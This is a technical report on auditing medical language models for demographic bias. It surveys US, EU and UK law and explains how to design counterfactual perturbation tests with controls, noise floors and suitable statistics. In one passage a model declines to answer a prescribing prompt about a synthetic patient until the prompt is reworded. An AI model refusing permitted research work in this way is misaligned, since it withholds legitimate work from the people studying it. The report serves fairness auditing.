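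California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to help decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of other laws, and only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary. State regulators can inspect the tool, but the statute doesn't specify how.

Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and later postponed its start from February to June 2026. The law remains contested, so a hospital there should check the current text before relying on any summary.

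### Where the law protects insurance status

Neither Title VI nor Section 1557 lists insurance status as a protected characteristic. A hospital whose model recommends different care for an uninsured patient doesn't violate either law for that reason alone. It could violate them if, for example, it deliberately used insurance status as a stand-in for race.

Patients have stronger protection in emergency care. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 (EMTALA) requires hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department to screen anyone who comes for treatment and to stabilise those with emergencies. They may not delay screening or stabilisation to ask about payment or insurance. The statute doesn't mention software, but a hospital would take a legal risk if its triage model made a man with chest pain wait longer because he was recorded as uninsured.

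California's Health and Safety Code is more explicit, naming insurance status, along with race and sex, among the characteristics that must not affect emergency care. It makes an exception where a characteristic such as age or sex is medically significant, which is close to the distinction Bellibatlu and colleagues draw in their registry.

Outside emergencies, American law generally allows insurance to affect care, and insurers routinely decide which drugs and procedures to cover. An auditor who tests whether insurance changes a referral or a choice of drug is therefore mostly applying a clinical and ethical standard. British equality law doesn't protect insurance status either. The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance as high-risk, but that rule applies to the insurer's software and doesn't make a patient's insurance status a protected attribute.

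### The European Union

European law still bans unjustified disparate effects, a ban that US agencies are abandoning. EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination by race in health care and by sex in services available to the public. Two product laws set more detailed requirements for medical models.

The EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it normally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent assessor called a notified body must examine it before sale. A general chatbot that a doctor consults about a patient isn't a medical device unless its maker intended that use.

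The AI Act of 2024 builds on this classification by treating any AI medical device that needs a notified body's assessment as high-risk. It separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take measures against them. They must also document the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which they intend it to be used. A developer would meet this last requirement by comparing its accuracy across groups. Perturbation tests could support the examination for bias, although the Act doesn't mention them.

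As adopted, the Act applied these duties to listed uses such as triage from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. On either timetable, the duties for AI that is high-risk as a medical device are not yet in force in December 2026. Whether they are in force for the listed triage systems depends on whether the postponement was adopted, so hospitals and developers need to check the Act's current consolidated text. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of most of the high-risk requirements and regulating their AI through device law instead.

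A developer needs to know patients' race to compare racial groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would extend the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI.

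Data protection law doesn't class sex or insurance status as sensitive in themselves, but it protects the health records in which auditors find them. A perturbation test on invented patients needs no personal data, so it is much easier to run in Europe than a group comparison, even though the comparison is closer to what the AI Act requires.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI as software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. It has sought to adapt device regulation to AI rather than seek a separate AI law. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators test ways of assessing new AI devices. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care.

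The Equality Act 2010 already applies to hospitals that use medical language models. It prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by race and sex, and an organisation can justify a practice that has an indirect discriminatory effect only by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Public bodies, including those in the National Health Service (NHS), must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. An NHS hospital considering a triage model would therefore have reason to run both a label swap, which is relevant to direct discrimination, and a group comparison, which is relevant to indirect discrimination.

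The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations, under certain conditions, to process data on racial or ethnic origin to monitor equality of treatment. This is broader than the AI Act's exception because it is not limited to developers of high-risk AI, but the hospital still needs to have recorded the patients' race.

### What hospitals can do for themselves

As the federal disclosure requirement ends, advice to American hospitals has shifted towards contracts. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 source attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again at every model update. Runquist offers hospital leaders a checklist to complete before buying a tool, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A contract can also secure what model cards never provided, such as a fixed version of the model for testing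 and access to the scores behind its answers. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is one argument for a federal rule.

Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record every output that staff override. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. If reviewers reversed none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58 percent of the requests it had not. These figures come from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

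These totals don't show which patients the AI wrongly held up. If a hospital or insurer keeps similar records with each patient's race, sex and insurance status, an auditor can check whether the errors affected one group more than others.

### Whether any rule requires looking inside the model

None of these rules requires an auditor to read or alter a model's activations. The AI Act comes closest, because it will let a notified body demand access to the trained model and its parameters for high-risk medical devices. The body can do so only if access is necessary to judge compliance and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The Act doesn't prescribe what the body should then do with them.

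Evidence that a model encodes race, sex or insurance status wouldn't settle a discrimination claim on its own, because it doesn't show that the model relies on that information. A hospital could still use internal evidence to explain a disparity found by other means.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence it calls for | Method that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI (US) | In force; HHS ended disparate-impact liability in July 2026 | Intentional discrimination, with disparities as supporting evidence | Perturbation, supported by group comparison |
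| Section 1557, 45 CFR 92.210 (US) | In force | Reasonable efforts to identify tools with race, sex or other listed inputs and to reduce risk | Perturbation and group comparison, though it prescribes neither |
| HTI-1 model cards (US) | In force until 28 December 2026 | The developer's account of inputs and fairness | Group comparison, for the fairness figures |
| FDA guidance on AI devices (US) | Draft of January 2025; not binding | Performance by subgroup | Group comparison |
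| EMTALA (US) | In force | No delay to emergency screening or treatment to ask about insurance | Perturbation of insurance status, as a warning sign |
| SB 1120 (California) | In force | No direct or indirect discrimination in insurers' decisions on medical necessity | Perturbation and group comparison |
| AI law (Texas) | In force | Intent to discriminate | Perturbation, as partial evidence |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | In force | Safety and performance in the intended patients | Group comparison |
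| AI Act (EU) | Duties for medical devices not yet in force | Examination for bias and accuracy for specific groups | Group comparison, supported by perturbation; access to the model's parameters only as a last resort |
| Equality Act 2010 (UK) | In force | No direct discrimination and no unjustified indirect discrimination | Perturbation for direct, group comparison for indirect |

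## Designing a counterfactual perturbation test

These rules don't specify how to build a perturbation test, and small design choices can create or hide a difference between two patients. Before the first run, the auditor should choose the cases, freeze their clinical text, choose the cues, add controls, fix the output format and pick the decisions to compare, so that the results can't influence the design.

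### Choosing the cases

The most useful cases are ones where the attribute shouldn't matter and the answer could plausibly go either way. If the man with chest pain had an electrocardiogram that clearly showed a heart attack, almost any model would treat the case as urgent whatever the prompt said about his race. But if his symptoms put him on the border between levels 2 and 3, a single word could change the answer. A test made only of borderline cases would exaggerate how often this happens to ordinary patients, so Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case for each of four kinds of task.

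Real records preserve the wording used in practice. Invented cases are easier to control, and unpublished ones can't have been in a model's training data. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* combines six unpublished cases with 50 from Q-Pain, a clinician-written set. Q-Pain has been public since 2021, so some models may have been trained on it, but that would affect every version of a case equally.

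A case can also contain a fact that determines the answer. In a pilot for the same audit, each case stated the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and the models anchored on it. The researchers replaced the number with behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a limb, because they could otherwise have mistaken copied ratings for evidence of equal treatment. They also checked how much of the variation in each model's ratings came from differences between the cases, because a model that rates everyone's pain 8 will show no difference by race.

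### Freezing the clinical text

The auditor writes each case once, with a gap for the cue, and keeps every other character the same. This is simple for race or insurance. For sex, the auditor also has to change every pronoun and remove details that fit only one sex, such as an enlarged prostate.

Holding everything but the label constant is harder when the model works in several steps. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a model rate urgency, order tests, read the results, prescribe and write up the case. They fixed the order of the steps and prepared one set of test results per case, so that the same test always returned the same result. The model could still order different tests for different patients and so see different results. The researchers left this variation in because it is a real way for a label to affect later decisions.

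Their pilot also shows that if one version of a prompt needs rewording, every version needs the same change. The model declined to answer the prescribing prompt for the reference patient, so the researchers sent it again with an added explanation that the cases were synthetic. They didn't add that explanation to the other versions, and therefore had to discard the comparisons for both prescribing decisions.

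Automatic editing can produce worse errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They ran each question once unchanged and six times with an added opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The software was supposed to keep the patient's age if the question gave one and use 45 otherwise.

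One question concerned a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The software missed her age, and one version introduced a 45-year-old white man, then ran straight into the original description of the woman seeing her doctor. MedGemma 27B changed its answer under four of the six openings, and an automated judge labelled two of the new explanations as stereotyping. But the opening had also added a second person, a different age and broken grammar. The model's original reasoning had included the fact that the patient was a young adult, so the different age alone might explain the changed answers.

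Another question was about the statistics of a study. The model's answer did not change when "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" or any of the other five openings was added in front of it. The researchers present this as an example of robustness, but the question had no patient whose race could have mattered.

Malformed pairs can therefore push a flip rate up or down, and the study's overall rate of 20.3 percent includes both kinds. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention". An auditor can avoid most such errors by dropping questions without a patient, replacing the existing patient description instead of adding a new one, and then reading a sample of the finished prompts.

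### Choosing the cues

| Cue | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "Black man", "Medicaid" | Clear signal that changes little else | May trigger a guarded answer |
| Name | "DeShawn Jefferson" | Closer to how race appears in ordinary text | Weak signal that also suggests class or age |
| Pronoun | "she", "her" | Appears in almost every note | Signals only sex, and must change throughout |
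| Indirect cue | Dialect, earlier conversation | Closest to some real uses | Changes wording, length or topic as well |

Developers train chat models to respond carefully when race or sex comes up, so a stated label may produce a guarded answer that a name in an ordinary note would not. The pain-management audit tested names as well as labels for this reason. However, auditors can't assume that labels always understate bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that telling a model that someone spoke a German dialect increased bias more than having the person write in it.

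A major advantage of labels is that models usually detect them. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to guess a user's race. When the prompt called the user Black, LLaMA-3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 guessed correctly more than 99 percent of the time, and OLMo2-7B did so 65 percent of the time. With names associated with Black Americans, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly only 9 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the list of names. If swapping names doesn't change a model's output, the model may not have connected the names with race.

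A test also needs several names per group, because any single name may be rare, belong to a celebrity or suggest a particular generation. In the pain-management audit's own cases, Black men are called Jamal Washington or DeShawn Jefferson, and the researchers compare each with a different white man's name. If one swap lowered the pain rating by half a point and the other raised it by half a point, an auditor who tested only one pair would report a racial effect whose direction depended on the pair chosen. Two names per group can reveal this problem, but averaging out the effects of individual names takes more. The researchers used ten per group for the Q-Pain cases.

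Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names per combination of race and sex from each of three lists. Although the lists had few names in common, they produced almost identical patterns of answers, which suggests that 50 names are plenty. Adding more names doesn't remove associations that a whole group of names shares, such as an impression of income. It also helps to check how people perceive the names, which the researchers in the pain-management audit didn't do for their Hispanic and Asian names.

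Pronouns are a good cue for sex because clinicians use them in nearly every note, but an auditor can easily miss one when changing a patient's sex. Replacing "58-year-old man" with "58-year-old woman" but leaving "he takes a drug for high blood pressure" makes the case contradictory. A test that uses names to signal race should keep the pronouns fixed so that the comparison doesn't mix race with sex.

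### When cues for the same group disagree

Many auditors signal race or sex with a single cue and report the result as the effect of race or sex itself. Tonneau and colleagues tested this practice with 14.8 million prompts in which people sought advice on health, salaries or the law. The health prompts described symptoms and asked whether the person should seek care. The researchers signalled race in four ways: a label, a name, an earlier conversation with a Black or white user, and a translation of the prompt into African American English.

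For each cue, they measured how far the model's answer to each prompt shifted from its answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean two cues had the same pattern of effects, and 0 would mean their effects were unrelated. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Black and white versions of the same kind of cue correlated at 0.98, while different kinds of cue for the same group correlated at 0.66.

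The cues also gave conflicting results about which group fared better. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Cues for sex also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a different direction from most cues in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for sex.

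With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can count as a reversal, and the differences for names and earlier conversations were mostly close to zero. The result most cues agree on isn't necessarily right. Dialect, which disagreed with the majority most often, had no white counterpart, so the researchers compared it with standard English. Still, the results are strong evidence against treating any single cue as a measure of race in general.

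Part of the explanation is that some cues signal race more clearly than others. Cues also change other features of the prompt. The earlier conversations raised its reading level and the dialect lowered it, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2-7B never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model. Grammar or informality may have caused those changes. The user would receive different advice either way, but the remedy might depend on the cause.

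Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, along with the range. They also recommend checking what else each cue conveys and how readily the model infers the group from it. An auditor can then give most weight to the cues that the deployed model will see. These are mainly labels, pronouns and perhaps names for a hospital tool that reads clinicians' notes, while dialect matters much more for a chatbot that patients write to.

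### Adding controls

The simplest control is to state a value for each attribute in every version. Bellibatlu and colleagues originally added "with limited English proficiency" to some patients' descriptions and nothing to the others, so any difference could have come from the longer sentence. They changed the design so that every description said either "full English" or "limited English".

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on children's emergency cases. They added one line of context, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and compared the model's answer with its answer to the same case with no added line. This comparison mixes the effect of being uninsured with the effect of adding any line at all. Suppose the uninsured line led a model to rate 7 of 100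 cases as less urgent, and a line saying the child had commercial insurance did the same for 6 of those 7. Being uninsured would then account for only one of the seven changes. Aljohani and colleagues included both lines, so their design allows a direct comparison between them, but they calculated their main measures against the version with no line.

Three more controls deal with other explanations for a changed answer. For the man with chest pain, the full set of versions might look like this:

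| Version | Description of the patient | What a changed answer could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 58-year-old white man, private insurance | |
| Race | 58-year-old Black man, private insurance | The race label, or anything the controls detect |
| Insurance | 58-year-old white man, Medicaid insurance | The insurance label, or anything the controls detect |
| Identical re-run | 58-year-old white man, private insurance | Chance |
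| Sham attribute | 58-year-old brown-eyed man, private insurance | A reaction to any personal detail |
| Rare word | 58-year-old Tavorian man, private insurance | A reaction to an unfamiliar word |

"Tavorian" is an invented nationality. A rare-word version is useful because terms for different groups appear at different rates in training text, and a model might react to a word's rarity instead of its meaning. No wording can make the terms fully equivalent, since "Native American" is two words and "Black" is one, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also report the length of each version.

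In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, which covered 24 decisions on four cases, re-running the identical prompt changed five decisions, adding a sham attribute changed two, and adding an invented nationality changed one. Changing the patient from a white man with private insurance to a Black woman on Medicaid changed six. Without the re-run for comparison, those six changes would have looked like evidence that the model relied on the patient's race, sex or insurance status. The pilot was far too small to establish or exclude an effect, and a reworded prompt also contaminated some of the comparisons. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose attributing changes to an attribute only to the extent that they outnumber those produced by the largest of the three controls, which requires enough repeated runs to estimate each control well.

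These controls guard against false alarms, but an auditor also needs to know that the test could detect a real effect. To check this, the auditor can change a clinical fact that ought to matter, for example by lowering the man's oxygen saturation from 97 to 85 percent, and confirm that the model rates the case as more urgent. This is safer than the check Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest, which relies on the known undertreatment of Black patients' pain. If a model doesn't recommend weaker pain relief for Black patients, they would conclude that the test isn't measuring this disparity properly, but a model without that bias would produce the same result.

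### Fixing the output and the decisions

A fixed output format lets software compare thousands of answers without anyone having to interpret them. Aljohani and colleagues allowed only the five ESI levels. The pain-management audit required a pain score from 0 to 10, one of four classes of painkiller and a one-sentence reason. After a small model left out a required field in a trial run, the researchers enforced the format more strictly for the Q-Pain cases.

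The auditor should count unusable answers separately for each version. If a model refuses to answer more often for one group, discarding the refusals removes part of the evidence.

A rigid format hides differences in tone and explanation, and it can itself change the result. The pain-management audit cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which the choice between rating and ranking people affected the results about as much as their demographic characteristics did. The best choice is usually the format and instructions that the hospital will use. Aljohani and colleagues told the models to ignore race, insurance and similar facts when choosing a level, so their results may not apply to a hospital whose prompt lacks that instruction.

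The test should compare decisions that matter to patients and have clear criteria. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared six yes-or-no decisions, including admission, intensive care and whether to give any opioid. The least stable decision on their main model was whether to be cautious about prescribing controlled substances. That question had no criteria, so they couldn't tell whether the model was unstable or the question was vague. Decisions also have to suit the case, since a question about opioids reveals little if the patient has no pain.

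Direction needs its own measure. Aljohani and colleagues subtract the original ESI level from the new one:

ΔESI = ESI<sub>changed</sub> − ESI<sub>original</sub>

A move from level 2 to level 3 is scored as +1, a less urgent rating. Positive and negative changes are reported separately. Keeping all five levels is better than recording only whether the case reached level 1 or 2, since that would miss a move from 3 to 4. If the model's raw scores are available, the logit difference can detect even smaller effects.

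### What changing a word can and can't establish

The term "counterfactual" promises more than a word swap delivers. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Their condition is

P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

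where *A* is the protected attribute, *X* is everything else observed about the person, *Ŷ* is the prediction and *U* stands for background factors that the attribute doesn't cause. To apply it, an analyst needs a causal model of how these are connected. The analyst infers *U* from what is known about the person, changes *A*, recalculates everything in *X* that depends on *A*, and then makes the prediction again.

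Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define a narrower standard for text, which they call counterfactual token fairness. If *x* is a text, *x′* is the same text with one identity word swapped for another, and *f* is the model's score, the standard requires

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every such pair, where ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept. This needs no causal model. Garg and colleagues also exclude pairs for which the right answers may differ, much as the registry of defensible differences does.

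A model can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than other drivers. Suppose a driver's liking for red is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, and *U* is aggressiveness, which determines the risk of an accident. A driver in the group with *X* = 3 has an aggressiveness of 2.

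An insurer that sets the price by *X* alone passes the swap test, because changing the race on the form leaves the price at 3. But if the driver had belonged to the other group, *X* would have been 2 and the price lower, so the price is unfair by Kusner and colleagues' definition. An insurer that uses *X* − *A* would charge the driver 2 whichever group they belonged to, so its price is fair by that definition. It fails the swap test, however, because changing only the race on the form raises the price to 3. The same problem could arise in a medical model if a recorded fact, such as the number of earlier hospital visits, reflected both illness and access to care.

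Some critics doubt that the broader question has an answer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal models treat sex or race as a separate trait that produces social effects, when many of those effects are part of what the category means. For comparison, nobody can isolate the effect of being Catholic by holding belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass fixed, because these help make someone Catholic. Similarly, it may be incoherent to imagine a Black patient as white with everything else about him unchanged. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that counterfactual methods might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

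Kusner and colleagues reply that it would be counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which people can make. For example, employers who receive job applications with randomly assigned names respond to a change in perceived race. Garg and colleagues avoid most of the dispute by pointing out that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity.

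That reply works well for medical language models, which receive only text. If replacing "white" with "Black" moves the man with chest pain from level 2 to level 3, a hospital has a reason to object without settling what race is. But part of the criticism still applies, because someone has to decide which words signal race and which are clinical facts to hold fixed. A note about an interpreter or missed appointments could be either. Different cues also gave inconsistent results in Tonneau and colleagues' study, as one would expect if there were no single effect of race to measure. An auditor should therefore report the change as an effect of the label "Black" rather than of race.

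A model can also pass every swap and still perform badly for one group. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same answer to both versions of each text but is correct only in contexts where one group usually appears. Similarly, a medical model might ignore the word "Black" but be poor at recognising sickle cell disease, which in the United States mostly affects Black patients. It would then give the same wrong answer to both versions of a sickle cell case.

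## Separating a demographic effect from the model's own randomness

An auditor who re-runs an identical prompt many times learns how often the model's answer changes by chance. That rate is the instability floor.

### Measuring the instability floor

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each, with the same patient description, on a model that its provider's software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. Each case's ten runs form 45 pairs, so comparing six decisions within each pair gave 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases. The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7 percent. The rate ranged from 2.2 percent for intensive care to 17.9 percent for caution about controlled substances.

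Across this model and five others, the overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The figures for three of the models show how much it depends on the decision:

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2.2% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Any opioid | 2.5% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| Referral | 7.5% | 33.1% | 0% |
| ESI level 1 or 2 | 7.6% | 43.9% | 0% |
| Admission | 14.2% | 22.1% | 3.5% |
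| Caution about controlled substances | 17.9% | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| All six | 8.7% | 21.5% | 2.5% |

If changing a patient's race altered 40 percent of Llama's triage decisions on these cases, that would be no more than chance produces. For Qwen, even a few changes would be worth investigating. An auditor can't estimate a model's noise floor, the rate at which its decisions change by chance, from that of a similar model. The two smallest models, each with about 4 billion parameters, had the lowest and highest noise floors of the six.

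The floor also depends on the cases. Claude Haiku gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all the instability came from the other 21. Bellibatlu and colleagues had earlier tried only four cases and got a floor of 13.6 percent, and two of the six decisions seemed never to change. It is therefore best to measure the floor on the same cases as the audit. Because providers can update a hosted model without notice, Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend running the case versions in random order and recording the time of each run.

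### Temperature zero and majority voting

At temperature zero, the floor fell to zero for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and from 23.8 to 2.7 percent for the fourth. A model hosted by Groq still changed 2.3 percent of its decisions. Hosting services process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences in the scores can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

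An audit should use the same temperature as the hospital's system, which may not be zero. Suppose that, at the hospital's setting, the model rates the man with chest pain level 3 instead of level 2 with probability 0.3 when the prompt calls him white and 0.4 when it calls him Black. At temperature zero, the model would choose level 2 in both cases, and the audit would miss the difference. If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.55, the difference would still be ten points, but at temperature zero the model would always choose level 2 when the prompt calls him white and level 3 when it calls him Black.

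The auditor can also run each prompt several times and take the most common answer. Voting over five runs cut Claude Haiku's floor by 39 percent, from 8.7 to 5.3 percent, although the uncertainty interval for the reduction ran from 18 to 64 percent. Voting also distorts the size of an effect. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.3 for one group and 0.4 for another, voting over five runs changes these to about 0.16 and 0.32, widening the gap from 10 points to 15. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 become about 0.01 and 0.06, so the same 10-point gap shrinks to 5. The auditor should average the answers instead, unless the hospital will also use voting.

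### Why the flip rate hides a real effect

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision, subtracting the floor from the flip rate gives the square of the effect of race rather than the effect itself, and this square is usually tiny.

Let *p* be the probability of "yes" for the original prompt and *q* the probability for the changed one. Two independent runs of the original differ if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, so its floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The floor of the changed prompt is 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each prompt differs with probability

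flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

The average of the two floors is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which is (*q* − *p*)². Therefore

flip rate = average of the two floors + (*q* − *p*)²

In the chest-pain example, "yes" means level 3, *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.4. The floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. The effect is 0.1, so its square adds 0.01, which raises the expected flip rate to 0.46. In 1,000 such cases, the auditor would expect 460 changes instead of the 450 expected with no demographic effect. Chance alone moves that count by about 16 either way, so a model that rates Black patients as less urgent ten percentage points more often would look unbiased.

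Measuring the floor on only one version of the prompt adds a further error, which can hide bias or exaggerate it. Suppose the probability of a given answer is 0.7 with the original prompt and 0.8 with the changed one. The original prompt's floor is 0.42 but the flip rate is 0.38, so the model's answers would seem steadier when the race changed than when nothing did. The changed prompt's floor is 0.32, and subtracting the average of the two floors, 0.37, from the flip rate again leaves 0.01, the squared effect. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 and 0.2, the original prompt's floor is 0.18 and the flip rate is 0.26. The squared effect accounts for only 0.01 of that 0.08 gap.

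### Testing the direction of the changes

The flip rate does not reveal the effect because it counts changes in both directions together. The model gives level 2 to the white version and level 3 to the Black version in about 280 of the 1,000 cases (0.7 × 0.4 × 1,000), and does the opposite in about 180 (0.3 × 0.6 × 1,000).

The McNemar test compares these two counts and ignores the cases in which the answer stayed the same. If the label had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Tossing 460 coins would usually give between about 210 and 250 heads. A split at least as uneven as 280 to 180 would occur only about three times in a million. The data are therefore strong evidence of an effect, even though the flip rate showed almost nothing.

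The test needs only one run of each version per case and no separate estimate of the floor, but it does need enough changes between versions. With only four changes, the p-value is 0.125 even if all four go in the same direction, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a shift of ten percentage points in every case, using their main model's actual rates. The test detected the shift in almost none of the simulated audits with 16 cases, 44 percent of those with 100 and 94 percent of those with 300.

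### Pairing runs on the random seed

An auditor who controls the seed can remove some of the noise by giving both versions the same random draws. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "level 3" if the number is below that answer's probability. If both versions use the same number, their answers differ only when it falls between 0.3 and 0.4. The 1,000 cases would then produce about 100 changes, all in the same direction, instead of 280 in one direction and 180 in the other.

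*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that giving two models the same source of randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them. The gain is less dependable with long answers, probably because the two texts diverge once a single word differs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* compared flip rates on the same seed and on different seeds. For one Qwen model, the same-seed rate was 18 percent of the different-seed rate. But using the same seed made no difference for half of the 22 model configurations that accepted a seed, including all those set to reason at length before answering.

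Pairing runs on the seed is harmless even when it doesn't help. But the formula for the flip rate assumes independent runs, so an auditor who compares flips with the floor set by the model's own randomness has to use different seeds for both.

### Counting cases instead of responses

Running six cases 100 times each produces 600 pairs of answers, but they still come from only six cases. If one case contains a detail that interacts with the word "Black", it will produce a difference in run after run. Treating the 600 pairs as independent would make this quirk look like a general pattern.

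*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the margin of error on a reading test with several questions about each passage tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns against ignoring the grouping of repeated answers. The same error arises when different names or wordings of one case are treated as independent. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases to estimate uncertainty.

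The remedy is to average the repeats within each case and analyse one difference per case. With six cases, the differences can have 2⁶ = 64 patterns of plus and minus signs. Even if all six differences point the same way, a test that randomly reverses the signs can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/64, or 0.031.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Six decisions and five patient descriptions make 30 comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, an unbiased model would produce an average of 1.5 false positives, and the chance of at least one would be 79 percent if the comparisons were independent.

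The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Either procedure has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including the uninteresting ones. The pain-management audit compared seven patient identities with a white man, so its smallest p-value had to be below 0.0071. The part of the audit with six cases could not produce a p-value that small, whatever the models did, so the researchers relied on a larger set of 50 cases.

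### How small an effect the audit could detect

An auditor can work out before the first run whether a test is large enough. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models, which works equally well for two versions of a prompt. The smallest difference that the test will detect 80 percent of the time, at a threshold of 0.05, is

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K*) / *n*]

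Here *n* is the number of cases and *K* is the number of runs per version. The variances between runs of the two versions are σ₁² and σ₂², and ω² measures how much the true effect varies from case to case. For a yes-or-no decision, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), which is half the floor.

In the chest-pain example, σ₁² is 0.21 and σ₂² is 0.24. If the effect is the same in every case, ω² is zero, and 100 cases with one run per version could detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. Detecting the actual ten-point difference takes about 350 cases.

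Repeating each of the 100 cases ten times would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 6 points, but repeats help less when the effect varies between cases. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and more runs could not lower it below about 6.6. Repeats are still often worthwhile, because randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, as Wang (2025) found by analysing millions of answers in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

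### When a null result is evidence of equal treatment

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the model treats patients alike or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. Equivalence testing separates these possibilities. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then checks whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it.

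In three hypothetical triage audits, the answer changes in 20 percent of cases, and the version describing the patient as Black gets the less urgent answer five percentage points more often.

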